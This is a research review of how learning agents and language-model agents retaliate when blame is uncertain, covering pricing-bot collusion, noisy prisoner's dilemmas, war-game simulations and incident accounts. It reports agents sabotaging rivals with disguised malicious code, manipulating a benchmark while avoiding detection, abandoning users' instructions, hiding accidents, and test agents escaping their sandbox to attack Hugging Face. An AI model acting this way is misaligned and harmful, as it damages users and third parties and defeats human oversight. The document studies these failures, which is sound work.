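Bad luck can also make a cooperative partner look like a defector. In an example from Peysakhovich and Lerer, a person divides money by choosing between two dice, one that usually gives an equal split and one that seldom does. Someone who chooses the fairer die can still get an unlucky roll, and an agent that sees only the money would take this for defection. People make much the same mistake. In an experiment by Cushman and colleagues that Peysakhovich and Lerer cite, participants responded strongly to the outcome of the roll, even though they could have judged the choice of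 die.

On the server, an agent of this kind would blame B for a disk failure, or for files that C deleted. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest comparing the two players' rewards as a partial remedy for bad luck that affects both equally. A disk failure that slowed A and B alike would then not count against B, but a deletion by C that hurt only A still would.

### Price wars that nobody deserves

Pricing programs can face the same problem as Green and Porter's cartels. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learners act as the firms in a version of Green and Porter's market. Each period, each firm chooses its output, and the price is a demand level minus total output. Demand is 290 or 310 with equal probability. The firms earn an average of 10,000 each if they compete and 11,250 each if they restrict output perfectly.

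If both firms produce 75, the price is 160 when demand is high and 140 when it is low. But if one of them secretly produces 95 when demand is high, the price is also 140. The programs see only the last price, so they can't tell this cheating from weak demand.

They still learned to restrict output, although no one instructed them to and they could not communicate. The figures below are the share of the possible gain from collusion that the firms achieved, averaged over 1,000 runs.

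| | Constant demand | Variable demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Programs see both firms' output** | 84% | 80% |
| **Programs see only the price** | 90% | 76% |

Variable demand reduced the gain by about 4 percentage points when the programs had data on the firms' outputs and by about 13 when they had only the price. Calvano and colleagues attribute the difference, about 9 points, to imperfect monitoring. With larger swings in demand, this difference was about 17 points, but the firms still achieved 72% of the possible gain.

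When the researchers forced one program to overproduce, the other increased its output too, and both gradually returned to restraint. The same thing happened after a fall in demand, when neither program had cheated. Green and Porter's firms end a price war after a fixed number of periods, but these programs remember only the last price, so they can't count periods. They instead learned to retaliate less as the price recovers. This works like a proportional reply with a multiplier below 1, so the price war fades out.

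If the price wars are punishments, the programs have learned reciprocity that survives error. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a dispute over whether they are. Some researchers call collusion genuine only when a threat of punishment sustains high prices, and spurious when the programs have failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, make the most detailed case against the punishment reading. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in an earlier market by Calvano and colleagues, where firms set prices and see each other's exactly. They then switched learning off and tested each pair:

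- After a forced price cut by one program, the other cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and in 98% of pairs both returned to their old pattern. This matches the earlier evidence for punishment.
- After a forced price increase, the other program also cut its price in 960 pairs. Raising a price does a rival no harm.
- In 914 pairs, the two programs would return to the same pattern from any combination of prices whatever.
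- A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best possible plan for exploiting the partner raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average.
- When programs had to play partners from other training runs, the price increase from collusion shrank by 80%.

They conclude that prices stay high because neither program ever tries the profitable deviations. In another test that supports this, they matched each program with a grim-trigger partner that began by cooperating, and 77% of the programs undercut it within four periods, permanently losing its cooperation.

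These tests leave the question open for markets where rivals' actions are hidden. In the imperfect-monitoring study, the average program produced less after a high price and more after a low one, so its response did depend on the direction of the change. It also had more practice with each price, because it had only 37 to learn about, compared with 225 combinations in the other market. But an average over 1,000 runs can hide erratic individual programs, so the same tests would have to be run there to be sure. The programs also need a great deal of practice, and the journal version by Calvano and colleagues adds the condition that they have "enough time to complete the learning".

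The collapse with unfamiliar partners matters whichever side is right about punishment. Two agents may recover smoothly from every error a tester introduces because they have adapted to each other, yet each may be unable to recover with any other partner.

### Inferring what the partner meant

The pricing programs respond to an outcome without estimating why it happened. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built an agent that estimates whether its partner meant to defect. The agent plays the usual prisoner's dilemma, with execution errors at a rate of e. It is given e and infers the intentions behind the moves as hidden states.

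It also has to learn its partner's rule. It counts how the partner seems to respond to each outcome, and from these counts it estimates p, the chance that the partner means to cooperate after a round of mutual cooperation. When it then sees a defection, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the defection was a slip:

ep / (ep + (1 − e)(1 − p)).

This probability is above one half only if p is greater than 1 − e. An agent that looks at one round at a time therefore excuses a defection as a slip only if it was already more than 1 − e confident that its partner would mean to cooperate. This threshold rises as slips become rarer. At an error rate of 1%, the agent must have been more than 99% sure.

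The agent that played against copies of itself looked five rounds ahead. In Mahadew and Shock's analysis, such an agent weighs the number of defections it has seen in five rounds against p⁵, the chance that its partner means to cooperate in all five. It can excuse up to two defections at each of the error rates below. This test is a little too lenient because it ignores partners who mean to defect in only some of the five rounds.

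The agent values information as well as payoff, so it prefers actions that will reveal its partner's intentions or rule, a method called active inference. This leads it to try cooperation early against tit-for-tat, learn that its partner reciprocates, and then keep cooperating. At an error rate of 10%, it achieved mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat in 70% of rounds. A version that did not value information did so in less than 20% of rounds at any appreciable error rate.

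Mahadew and Shock compared the agent that infers intentions with an otherwise similar one that takes moves at face value, running every condition 30 times for 5,000 rounds. Against tit-for-tat, they report an advantage for inferring intentions that shrinks to nothing as the error rate reaches 25%. The advantage looks small. In the shorter runs they used to choose settings, the two agents averaged 2.78 and 2.77 points at an error rate of 5%, and both averaged 2.57 at 10%. An agent that always meant to cooperate would have earned about 2.64 at 10%.

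Both agents learned to exploit Pavlov by defecting continually. Inferring intentions made one agent slower to discover this, so it scored slightly less.

### How two accurate reasoners ruin cooperation

The agent did much worse when it played a copy of itself. The estimates of p in this table come from round 500, and the last column gives the share of all rounds in which both players cooperated.

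| Error rate | Learned p | Chance that one defection was a slip | p⁵ | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.4% | 52% | 79% | 80% |
| 10% | 90.7% | 52% | 61% | 60% |
| 15% | 76.1% | 36% | 25% | 25% |

Between error rates of 10% and 15%, cooperation collapses. The agents haven't lost the ability to distinguish slips from hostility. Even at 15%, a partner that means to cooperate throughout stays within the limit of two defections 97% of the time, and one that means to defect throughout does so only 3% of the time. The difference is that the partner really has become hostile. Mahadew and Shock trace how this happens:

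1. B defects by mistake, perhaps more than once, and A comes to think it more likely than not that B meant to.
2. A now defects on purpose.
3. B sees the defection and correctly concludes that A is hostile, so B defects on purpose as well.
4. Both agents add these defections to their counts, which lowers p. The next slip gets less benefit of the doubt.

Only the first of these judgments is wrong. After that, each agent reads the other's intentions correctly and is justified in retaliating, given what it knows. The first error also becomes harder to undo, because the agents excuse a single defection only after mutual cooperation. At an error rate of 5%, an agent that has just defected against a cooperating partner estimates only a 45% chance that the partner will intend to cooperate next.

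The agents misunderstand why their partners are hostile. Each assumes that its partner follows a fixed rule and tries to learn it, but the partner is changing its behaviour in response to the agent's own. Tit-for-tat does follow a fixed rule, so this collapse doesn't happen against it. A single deliberate defection changes a copy's beliefs but not what tit-for-tat will do in later years of play.

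Much simpler rules would have sustained cooperation better at a 15% error rate. The formula given earlier for generous tit-for-tat gives each player's cooperation rate, and the square of that rate is the share of rounds in which both players cooperate. The highest share that errors allow is (1 − e)², reached when both players always intend to cooperate.

| Error rate | Highest possible | Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving 10% | Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving a third | Inference, neutral start | Inference, expecting reciprocity |
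|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 54% | 77% | 80% | 87% |
| 10% | 81% | 41% | 62% | 60% | 80% |
| 15% | 72% | 35% | 52% | 25% | 71% |

At a 15% error rate, the agent with a neutral start reached 25%, the same as plain tit-for-tat. In a separate set of runs it averaged 2.11 points, below the 2.25 that plain tit-for-tat players earn. Forgiving a third of defections does far better, although a selfish partner could exploit that much forgiveness at these error rates.

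The last column shows how much cooperation depends on the agents' initial beliefs. Mahadew and Shock gave some agents initial counts that favoured reciprocity, and these agents cooperated almost as much as errors permit. Agents that began by expecting defection cooperated only 14% of the time at an error rate of 15%. A developer who deployed many copies of one agent could start them all with a belief that favours reciprocity. The experiments don't show how much these agents would lose to a partner that set out to exploit them.

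Learning more slowly also helped. In the runs used to choose settings, with an error rate of 5%, agents that updated their model of the partner every 50 rounds cooperated in 82% of rounds. Agents that updated it every 5 rounds cooperated in only 16%, because a few errors close together could change that model. Slow learners also preserved cooperation in Wolfe and Plotkin's population, but they did so by keeping their old behavior while others changed theirs.

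A tester who relied on those shorter runs would have overestimated how much the agents cooperate over longer ones. Over 1,000 rounds, the agents with the chosen settings cooperated 74% of the time at an error rate of 10% and 37% of the time at 15%. Over 5,000 rounds, they cooperated 60% and 25% of the time. There were only five short runs per setting, so chance may account for part of the difference, but a slow build-up of distrust would produce the same pattern.

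### What a known error rate hides

Mahadew and Shock give their agent the true error rate but don't give it to the competing agent, which they acknowledge makes the comparison uneven. On a server, nobody would tell A how likely B's cleanup command is to go wrong. Suppose the true rate is 10% and A has learned that B means to cooperate 90.7% of the time. If A believes the rate is 5%, it will put the chance that a defection was a slip at 34% instead of the correct 52%, and retaliate. If it believes the rate is 20%, it will put that chance at 71% and excuse defections that it shouldn't. A could try to learn the rate from experience, but frequent slips and occasional hostility leave similar records.

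Both players in this model also see every executed move and know whose it was. The results therefore don't cover false alarms that only one player sees, or cases where A blames B for what C did. The three-agent feud might be worse for reasoners of this kind than for tit-for-tat players, because A would keep the misattributed harm in its estimate of B.

A game with two moves also cannot show how severely a learning agent would punish. Jesse Clifton's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) warns about harsh punishment policies in advanced AI systems. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, A can reduce a cooperating partner's payoff by at most 3 points. An agent that can revoke credentials or delete backups has far more severe options, and training may do little to discourage them. If a threat works and nobody makes mistakes, the agent never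 carries it out. It then receives the same reward in training whether the threatened punishment is mild or ruinous, and the difference would appear only after the first error.

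## How do language-model agents respond when another agent harms them?

A language-model agent is a program whose next command comes from a model trained largely on human writing. It has therefore learned a great deal about revenge, apology and compromise before a conflict begins, whereas the agents trained on small games had to discover retaliation through play. It also has no fixed list of moves and can, for example, undo a rival's work, close the rival's account or write it a note.

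### Three agents and one codebase

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that gave language-model agents conflicting tasks. In each run, three copies of the same model had to rewrite one Python program on a shared machine, each in a different language, such as Rust, TypeScript or Go. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The experiment included 120 four-hour runs for each model.

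The agents repeatedly interfered with one another's work. Every model in the experiment soon assumed that somebody was obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage the others while protecting its own work. The agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and released self-replicating malicious code, some of it disguised as another agent's. The retaliation grew stronger as the runs went on, and automation made it last longer because scripts kept attacking after the agents that wrote them had moved on to other tasks.

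Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended.

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| **Force** | One agent locked the others out |
| **Passivity** | All but one agent refused to go on |
| **Truce** | All three agreed to stop, or to settle the matter some other way |
| **Unsettled** | The fight was still going on after four hours |

Most runs with the two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce.

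Agents can behave badly before they reach a truce. In some runs with the two Mythos models, one agent won by locking the others out, then reversed the lockout and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action sooner. On a server in real use, an hour's lockout could do lasting damage even if the agent later apologized.

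The truces began when an agent worked out that the others were following conflicting orders rather than acting out of hostility. It then explained this in a text file or commit message where the others would find it. Often it also apologised, removed its own malicious code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," referring to a program it had hidden. Contrite tit-for-tat similarly ends a feud by having the culprit give something up. An agent that removes its own sabotage loses an advantage, which makes its apology easier to believe than a message alone.

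In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test which language gave the fastest program and let the winner keep the codebase. The Rust agent expected to win, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen choosing them for that reason. The losers conceded gracefully and abandoned their users' instructions. This stopped the fighting, but two of the three users didn't get the program they had asked for, and no human had made that decision.

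Anthropic suspects that a good outcome depends on whether a model considers what the others are trying to do and has the judgment to stop and defer to a person. The experiment didn't test these explanations separately, and it covered only Anthropic's own models, always with three copies of the same model. Copies may make peace more easily because each reads a note written much as it would have written it. But they can also fail together, as when Anthropic had agents that could talk to each other play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

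### Misread intent or a real conflict?

The agents were wrong only about the reason for the first interference, which nobody had meant as obstruction. But once the sabotage started, each agent's belief that the others were working against it became true, as happens with A and B after a false accusation.

Correcting the first mistake would not have ended the conflict, because one program can't be written entirely in both Rust and TypeScript. Unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, two agents with incompatible orders have no outcome that serves them both. If they forgive each other but continue their tasks, they will keep overwriting each other's work. To end the conflict for good, one of them had to give up its task or let a person decide. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models readily mistake a planning accident for hostility, but much weaker evidence about how long they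 would fight over a misunderstanding alone.

Two further conditions would help separate the causes. In one, the agents would have compatible tasks and interfere with each other only by accident. In the other, they would know from the start that their orders conflict. The main cause would be misread intent if most of the sabotage disappeared in the second condition, and conflicting goals if it continued.

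Anthropic also did not vary how easily an agent could tell who had harmed it. Agents could have misidentified who harmed them, since the runs involved three parties and disguise was common. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that the TypeScript agent's automatic guard would leave it alone. The agent was trying to escape notice, but the third agent could easily have blamed the wrong rival. Counting how often agents retaliated against the wrong party would show whether this matters in practice.

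Two other Anthropic tests come closer to the problem of attribution. In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using partly overlapping reports from four informants. One informant lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any of them might lie. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Mythos 5, the newer model, was evidently better at using contradictions to discount a bad source.

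In the second test, groups of four agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring or investment. The facts all four had pointed to the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. If the same weakness affects accusations, an agent that alone saw C delete A's files might fail to persuade a group that already blamed B.

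### Simulated wars

Researchers have also had language models run countries in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model each run a fictional nation for 14 simulated days. Each day the nations sent messages and chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers scored each action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack, with posturing at 4 and violence at 28, and averaged the nations' total scores.

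Average scores were higher at the end of the simulation than at the start for every model, although most of these increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 rose the most, from 10.15 to 26.02 in a scenario that began without any attack. (Rivera and colleagues call this a rise "by 256%", but it is a rise to 256% of the starting value.)

Two other scenarios began just after one nation had attacked another, so the averages for the whole simulation give some idea of how much the initial attack mattered.

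| Average escalation score | No attack | After an invasion | After a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 9.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| **GPT-3.5** | 20.9 | 21.9 | 17.8 |
| **Claude 2.0** | 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| **Llama-2-Chat** | 4.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

An attack seems to have made little difference to how much the models escalated. Given margins of error between 0.6 and 3.3 points, only Llama-2-Chat's increase after a cyberattack is clear. The attack directly involved only two of the eight nations, so the average could hide strong retaliation by the victim. The models also escalated in the scenario without an attack, although some nations in it aimed to overturn the existing order, which put their goals in conflict with those of other nations.

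Rivera and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the models may have picked up a bias from scholars of international relations, who write more about how nations escalate than about how they back down. Safety training was associated with a large difference in behavior. A version of GPT-4 without it chose nuclear attacks for about 7% of its actions, while the ordinary GPT-4 never did. All these models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

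Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-player games as leaders of fictional nuclear powers, with six games for each pair of models and one for each model against a copy of itself. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Before choosing, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It also announced what it would do, truthfully or not.

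Payne rated the actions on a scale from −95 to 1,000, but the models didn't see the scale. A limited nuclear strike counts as 450 and all-out nuclear war as 1,000. In nine games, the models knew only that play would last at most 40 turns. The other 12 games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory would win.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
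| **Wins against other models, no deadline** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| **Wins against other models, deadline** | 6 of 8 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 escalated much less in games without a deadline. The median of its highest action per game was 175, which means moving nuclear weapons forward without using them, compared with 900 in games with a deadline. Payne attributes the difference to the prospect of certain defeat. GPT-5.2's reasoning supports him, since it wrote that it would have no later turn in which to recover. The theory of repeated games also gives a reason to escalate at a deadline, because nobody can punish a move in the last round. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have badly misjudged how this model behaves.

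Only 27% of the 285 conditional threats led the opponent to back down in the next turn. After an action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, opponents backed down 18% of the time according to Payne's main text, but 14% (4 of 28) according to his appendix. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

### Accidents that nobody admitted

Payne's games are the most relevant of these simulations to uncertain blame because they include execution errors. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, a category that starts with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps more severe. The model that chose the original action learned that the change was an accident, but its opponent saw only the harsher action.

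Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. Each model could make a public statement every turn, and the prompt invited it to consider mentioning the accident, but none ever did. Several planned to exploit the accident. GPT-5.2 noted that its opponent might now think it unpredictable, Gemini meant to use the same impression to secure territory it had gained, and Claude thought an accident might cover for a deliberate nuclear move.

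The opponents treated accidents as deliberate. After one accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude had a consistent bias towards escalation and that its announcements were unreliable. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances.

That judgment may be too harsh on Claude's opponents. Claude went beyond its announcement in 70% of its moderately severe actions and 60% of its most severe ones, whereas accidents affected at most about 15% of actions at the nuclear level. So at most about a quarter of the severe actions that exceeded Claude's announcements could have been accidents, and an opponent who assumed intent would usually have been right. GPT-5.2 exceeded its announcements in only about 10% of turns, so its opponents had much better reason to suspect an accident.

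The largest accidents were the most harmful events in the tournament. GPT-5.2 twice chose an extreme action short of all-out nuclear war, which an accident then escalated to all-out war. The first action was a final warning, and the second was strikes that GPT-5.2 described as strictly limited to military targets. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once.

Agents apologised in the shared codebase but not in Payne's game, perhaps partly because the game offered little to gain from honesty. One side's gain in territory was the other's loss, and no human was there to settle the dispute. A player could have claimed that a strike was accidental without giving anything up, so an opponent with opposed interests would have had little reason to believe the claim. The models also differed. Most of the peacemaking on the codebase came from models newer than Claude Sonnet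 4, so the two studies can't show whether the setting or the model explains the difference in behaviour.

The rules favoured escalation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, roughly in proportion to the difference in severity, so a model that replied mildly to a harsh move automatically lost territory. This probably explains some of the reluctance to concede. The prompts also encouraged escalation. One stated that whoever struck first would probably survive, and another that all options must be considered when the alternative was national annihilation.

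In response to the charge that the prompts were leading, Payne says that every model played both countries and that the models behaved very differently under the same instructions. Two copies of GPT-5.2, for example, played 40 turns without going beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. This is evidence against the idea that the prompts dictated the results, but the prompts may still have made every model more aggressive. Measuring that effect would require a version with neutral prompts and rules that don't reward the harsher move.

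Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but he counts every action ranked at or above a limited strike, including two, ranked at 850 and 950, that are only threats. He ran only 21 games, so many of the finer comparisons rest on very few cases, as he acknowledges.

### Can they recover from a betrayal?

The repeated prisoner's dilemma leaves out nations and weapons, so it shows more clearly whether a model forgives. Payne describes an earlier study, from 2025, in which he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in tournaments of this game. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when others exploited them, which proved disastrous against hostile opponents.

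In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 participants play repeated dilemmas, in which each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. People played against GPT-5.2, and a comparison group played against other people. Most participants knew that their partner was an AI. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 90% of games and rarely defected first. Its moves resembled tit-for-tat, but it punished defection for longer than people do. Anwar and Georgalos cite a finding by Akata and colleagues that GPT-4 was also slow to cooperate again after a single defection.

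GPT-5.2 was stricter than it needed to be. The payoffs in this game were 37 for defecting against a cooperator, 30 for mutual cooperation, 17 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. The reasoning behind generous tit-for-tat implies that a player could forgive up to 56% of defections and still leave its partner with no reason to defect. Long punishments did little damage in the experiment because everyone saw every move correctly, but they would do more damage if some defections were mistakes.

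A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got stuck in mutual defection because it misjudged its opponent. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das, Dube and colleagues (2026) had this model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, play 30-round games against five simple programs. After each sentence of reasoning, they measured the model's estimate of which program it was facing and whether it was about to defect.

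Against tit-for-tat, the model ended up with the wrong opponent in almost half of all rounds. In 94.6% of those rounds, it had found the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then talked itself out of it. The trouble grew worse as a game went on:

1. The prompt listed only the last ten rounds.
2. As mutual defections filled that list, tit-for-tat came to look like a program that always defects.
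3. The model then defected, and tit-for-tat copied it, which added another mutual defection to the list.
4. The model grew more confident over time whether or not it was right, so it seldom reconsidered.

After ten rounds of mutual defection, the model could not tell from the list which of the two programs it was facing. It could have found out by cooperating twice. With the payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 used for A and B, this test loses 2 points against a permanent defector. Against tit-for-tat, it gains 37 points if 20 rounds remain and the model then keeps cooperating. The test is worthwhile if there is more than about a 5% chance that the opponent is tit-for-tat.

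Unlike Mahadew and Shock's agent, the DeepSeek model apparently put no value on moves that would reveal its opponent's rule. In one game against a program that always cooperated, it cooperated for seven rounds, then defected for the remaining 23. An agent that forgave every defection would lose heavily against this model.

None of these games had injected errors. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) used error rates of 0 and 5%, but only in artificial matches for training a classifier to recognise four strategies, including tit-for-tat and Pavlov. They then applied the classifier to the moves of language models, which played without errors. These studies of repeated dilemmas therefore show how models respond to a deliberate defection, but not how often they would mistake an error for one.

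### What talking changes

In games against GPT-5.2, human participants cooperated in 49% of rounds without communication. A single chat before the game raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it to only 85%. Anwar and Georgalos think one chat was enough because the model was predictable. It followed the rule it had stated and seldom broke off cooperation, so there was little need for more chats to restore it.

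That would probably change if players sometimes misread each other. Anwar and Georgalos compare their results with an experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler in which people played one another and saw a correct report of each move only 90% of the time. In that experiment, talking before every round raised cooperation more than a single chat did. Nearly all the participants who could keep talking adopted forgiving strategies.

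The same study gives some evidence that people retaliate less against a machine. With a chat before every round, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against another person, used by an estimated 40% of participants. Nobody appeared to use it against GPT-5.2, and 40% seemed to cooperate whatever the model did, compared with 15% against a person. Anwar and Georgalos warn that these strategies are hard to tell apart, because cooperation was so common that few participants faced a defection. People also carried out only about half of the punishments they had threatened. They may be less lenient toward a machine that does real harm, and in other experiments people felt less guilt about exploiting an AI than about exploiting a person.

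Communication between language models has had more mixed effects. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four different models play a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation pays only if the others cooperate too. The models never cooperated without communication, but they cooperated 96.7% of the time when each could send one word beforehand. Nobody gains by betraying a cooperating group in this game, so the players have good reason to believe one another.

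The results were worse in a game where players could gain by betraying each other. Each player could contribute tokens to a common pool. In the standard version, the program multiplied the pool by 1.6 and shared it among all four players. Players could then punish another player by giving up one token to take three from them.

| | Contributions, no messages | Contributions, messages | Average earnings, no messages | Average earnings, messages |
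|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pool multiplied by 1.6** | 48% | 71% | 184.4 | 127.5 |
| **Pool multiplied by 4** | 55% | 100% | 457.9 | 480.0 |

With the lower multiplier, messages made the agents contribute more and earn less. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents that announced good intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment. Some of the punishment was disproportionate. In a related test without messages, one agent punished another for contributing 10 tokens when the rest had contributed 12 to 15. The agents' contributions alone don't show how much retaliation reduced their earnings.

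### Wording, language and memory

A model's apparent readiness to retaliate can change even when the conflict stays the same. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt or rerunning it changed the models' decisions. It also notes that models favour certain positions in a list of answers. The benchmark therefore repeats its questions with the answers in random order and adds different framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios, checks that Payne's 21 games did not include.

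The language of the prompt also matters. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which nine models advised a country in the last round of a ten-round crisis. The first nine rounds of escalation were fixed in advance, and the opponent had no nuclear weapons. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Huynh and colleagues found that switching between English and Vietnamese in a prisoner's dilemma could affect play as much as switching models. They also found that models played differently when every payoff was multiplied by the same factor, which leaves the strategic problem unchanged.

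Models also respond differently when a conflict is described as a game. Several refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine replied when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. Such experiments may measure what a model does when it thinks nothing is at stake. This objection applies less to the shared codebase, because the agents there ran real commands on real machines, although they could still have suspected a test.

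Researchers also decide what an agent remembers, and this can make past harms affect its decisions for longer. In Payne's games, the record of ordinary moves went back only five turns. The program kept a separate list of betrayals, which were nuclear-level actions that went far beyond what the opponent had announced. Each betrayal lost about 15% of its weight per turn, so it still had about a fifth of its original weight after ten turns. The opponent's accidents could enter this list, since the victim saw only the harsher action. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model suggests that remembering betrayals longer than ordinary moves is harmful, because groups do worst when they remember an early attack but not what led to it.

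Summaries can have a similar effect. Madmoun and Lahlou had some agents play a series of simpler games before the game with punishment. After each game, another model, Claude Opus 4.1, drew strategic lessons that the agents read before the next one. These agents earned 153.6 tokens on average, compared with 211.7 for agents that had played no earlier games. Many had concluded from short games, where defecting earns more, that betrayal was inevitable. When the researchers replaced the lessons with bland advice such as "Consider your options carefully", agents that had played the same earlier games earned 251.1.

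Agents that work across many sessions often depend on notes of this kind. If A writes only that B is hostile, it can't check that conclusion in its next session. A note that forty files disappeared while B was clearing out old storage would let A consider whether B meant to delete them, or deleted them at all.

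## How well can actions be traced to AI agents, and what limits retaliation when they cannot?

Suppose A carefully records that forty of its files are missing and asks the server's administrator who deleted them. The administrator needs to know which process ran the command, which model chose it, which person or firm operates that agent, and whose instruction the agent was following. The administrator may know any one of these without knowing the others.

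| | Usual evidence | What can break the link |
|---|---|---|
| **Process** | Credentials and system logs | Several agents share one credential, or the process has already ended |
| **Model** | The operator's or model provider's records | Copies leave the same traces, and an operator can swap one model for another |
| **Operator** | Account registrations and network addresses | The agent uses a stolen account or somebody else's machine |
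| **Instruction** | Task orders and messages | The order passed through other agents, or came from someone with no authority |

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which language-model agents had email accounts, a chat server and command-line access, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break them. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. Natalie, who had no authority over Ash, got it to keep a secret and then asked it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, so it reset its whole email account and lost access to its mail. Anyone who traced the reset to Ash and then to its operator would have blamed Chris, who hadn't asked for it.

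### The attack on Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, an intruder broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, blamed "an autonomous AI agent system" that had taken many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived computing environments. The company didn't know which model the agents used, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anybody can download.

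The agents belonged to the AI company OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, and they had broken out of the test environment. OpenAI didn't know that they were involved. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's own data. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes how it learned the truth:

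1. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. Nothing yet connected this with Hugging Face.
2. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face about replacing them.
3. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own intrusion.
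4. Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server, and the same outside account, in its own investigation.

None of these clues would have been enough alone. Someone who had broken into OpenAI could have used its server as cover, and OpenAI writes that the two credentials made it only "possible" that both firms were investigating the same incident. All the matches together are much harder to explain as coincidence. OpenAI also had records of what its agents had done, which would have been difficult for an outsider trying to frame the company to fake.

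OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On June 27, its staff traced suspicious scanning of the research network to the same kind of test, and the people on call said there was no need to stop it.

Even after July 20, it took weeks to work out which agents had done what. Until early July, many of OpenAI's agents had shared one credential for an internal software service, so the credential could not be used to tell them apart. The agents also turned the service into a message board. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents chose their own names, and METR at first mistook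 "PHASEONE", which began two of the names, for a stage of a project.

GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model took part in the intrusion. On July 19, agents running a third OpenAI model found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to the internal service. The access looked valid even though a different model was now using it.

No person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but agents gave one another orders. METR estimates that a single agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with that agent, sometimes through other agents. Hugging Face believed that the agents' motive was to steal the answers to their test, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked.

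### What a counter-attack could have hit

Suppose Hugging Face had used software that automatically struck back at every machine and account involved in the attack. Before July 20, it could have hit any of these:

| Possible target | Part in the attack | Who would have suffered |
|---|---|---|
| **An application on the cloud service Modal** | Agents took it over and worked from it | Whoever ran it, and perhaps other Modal customers |
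| **An account on an unnamed storage service** | Agents kept files there | A user whose credentials had leaked |
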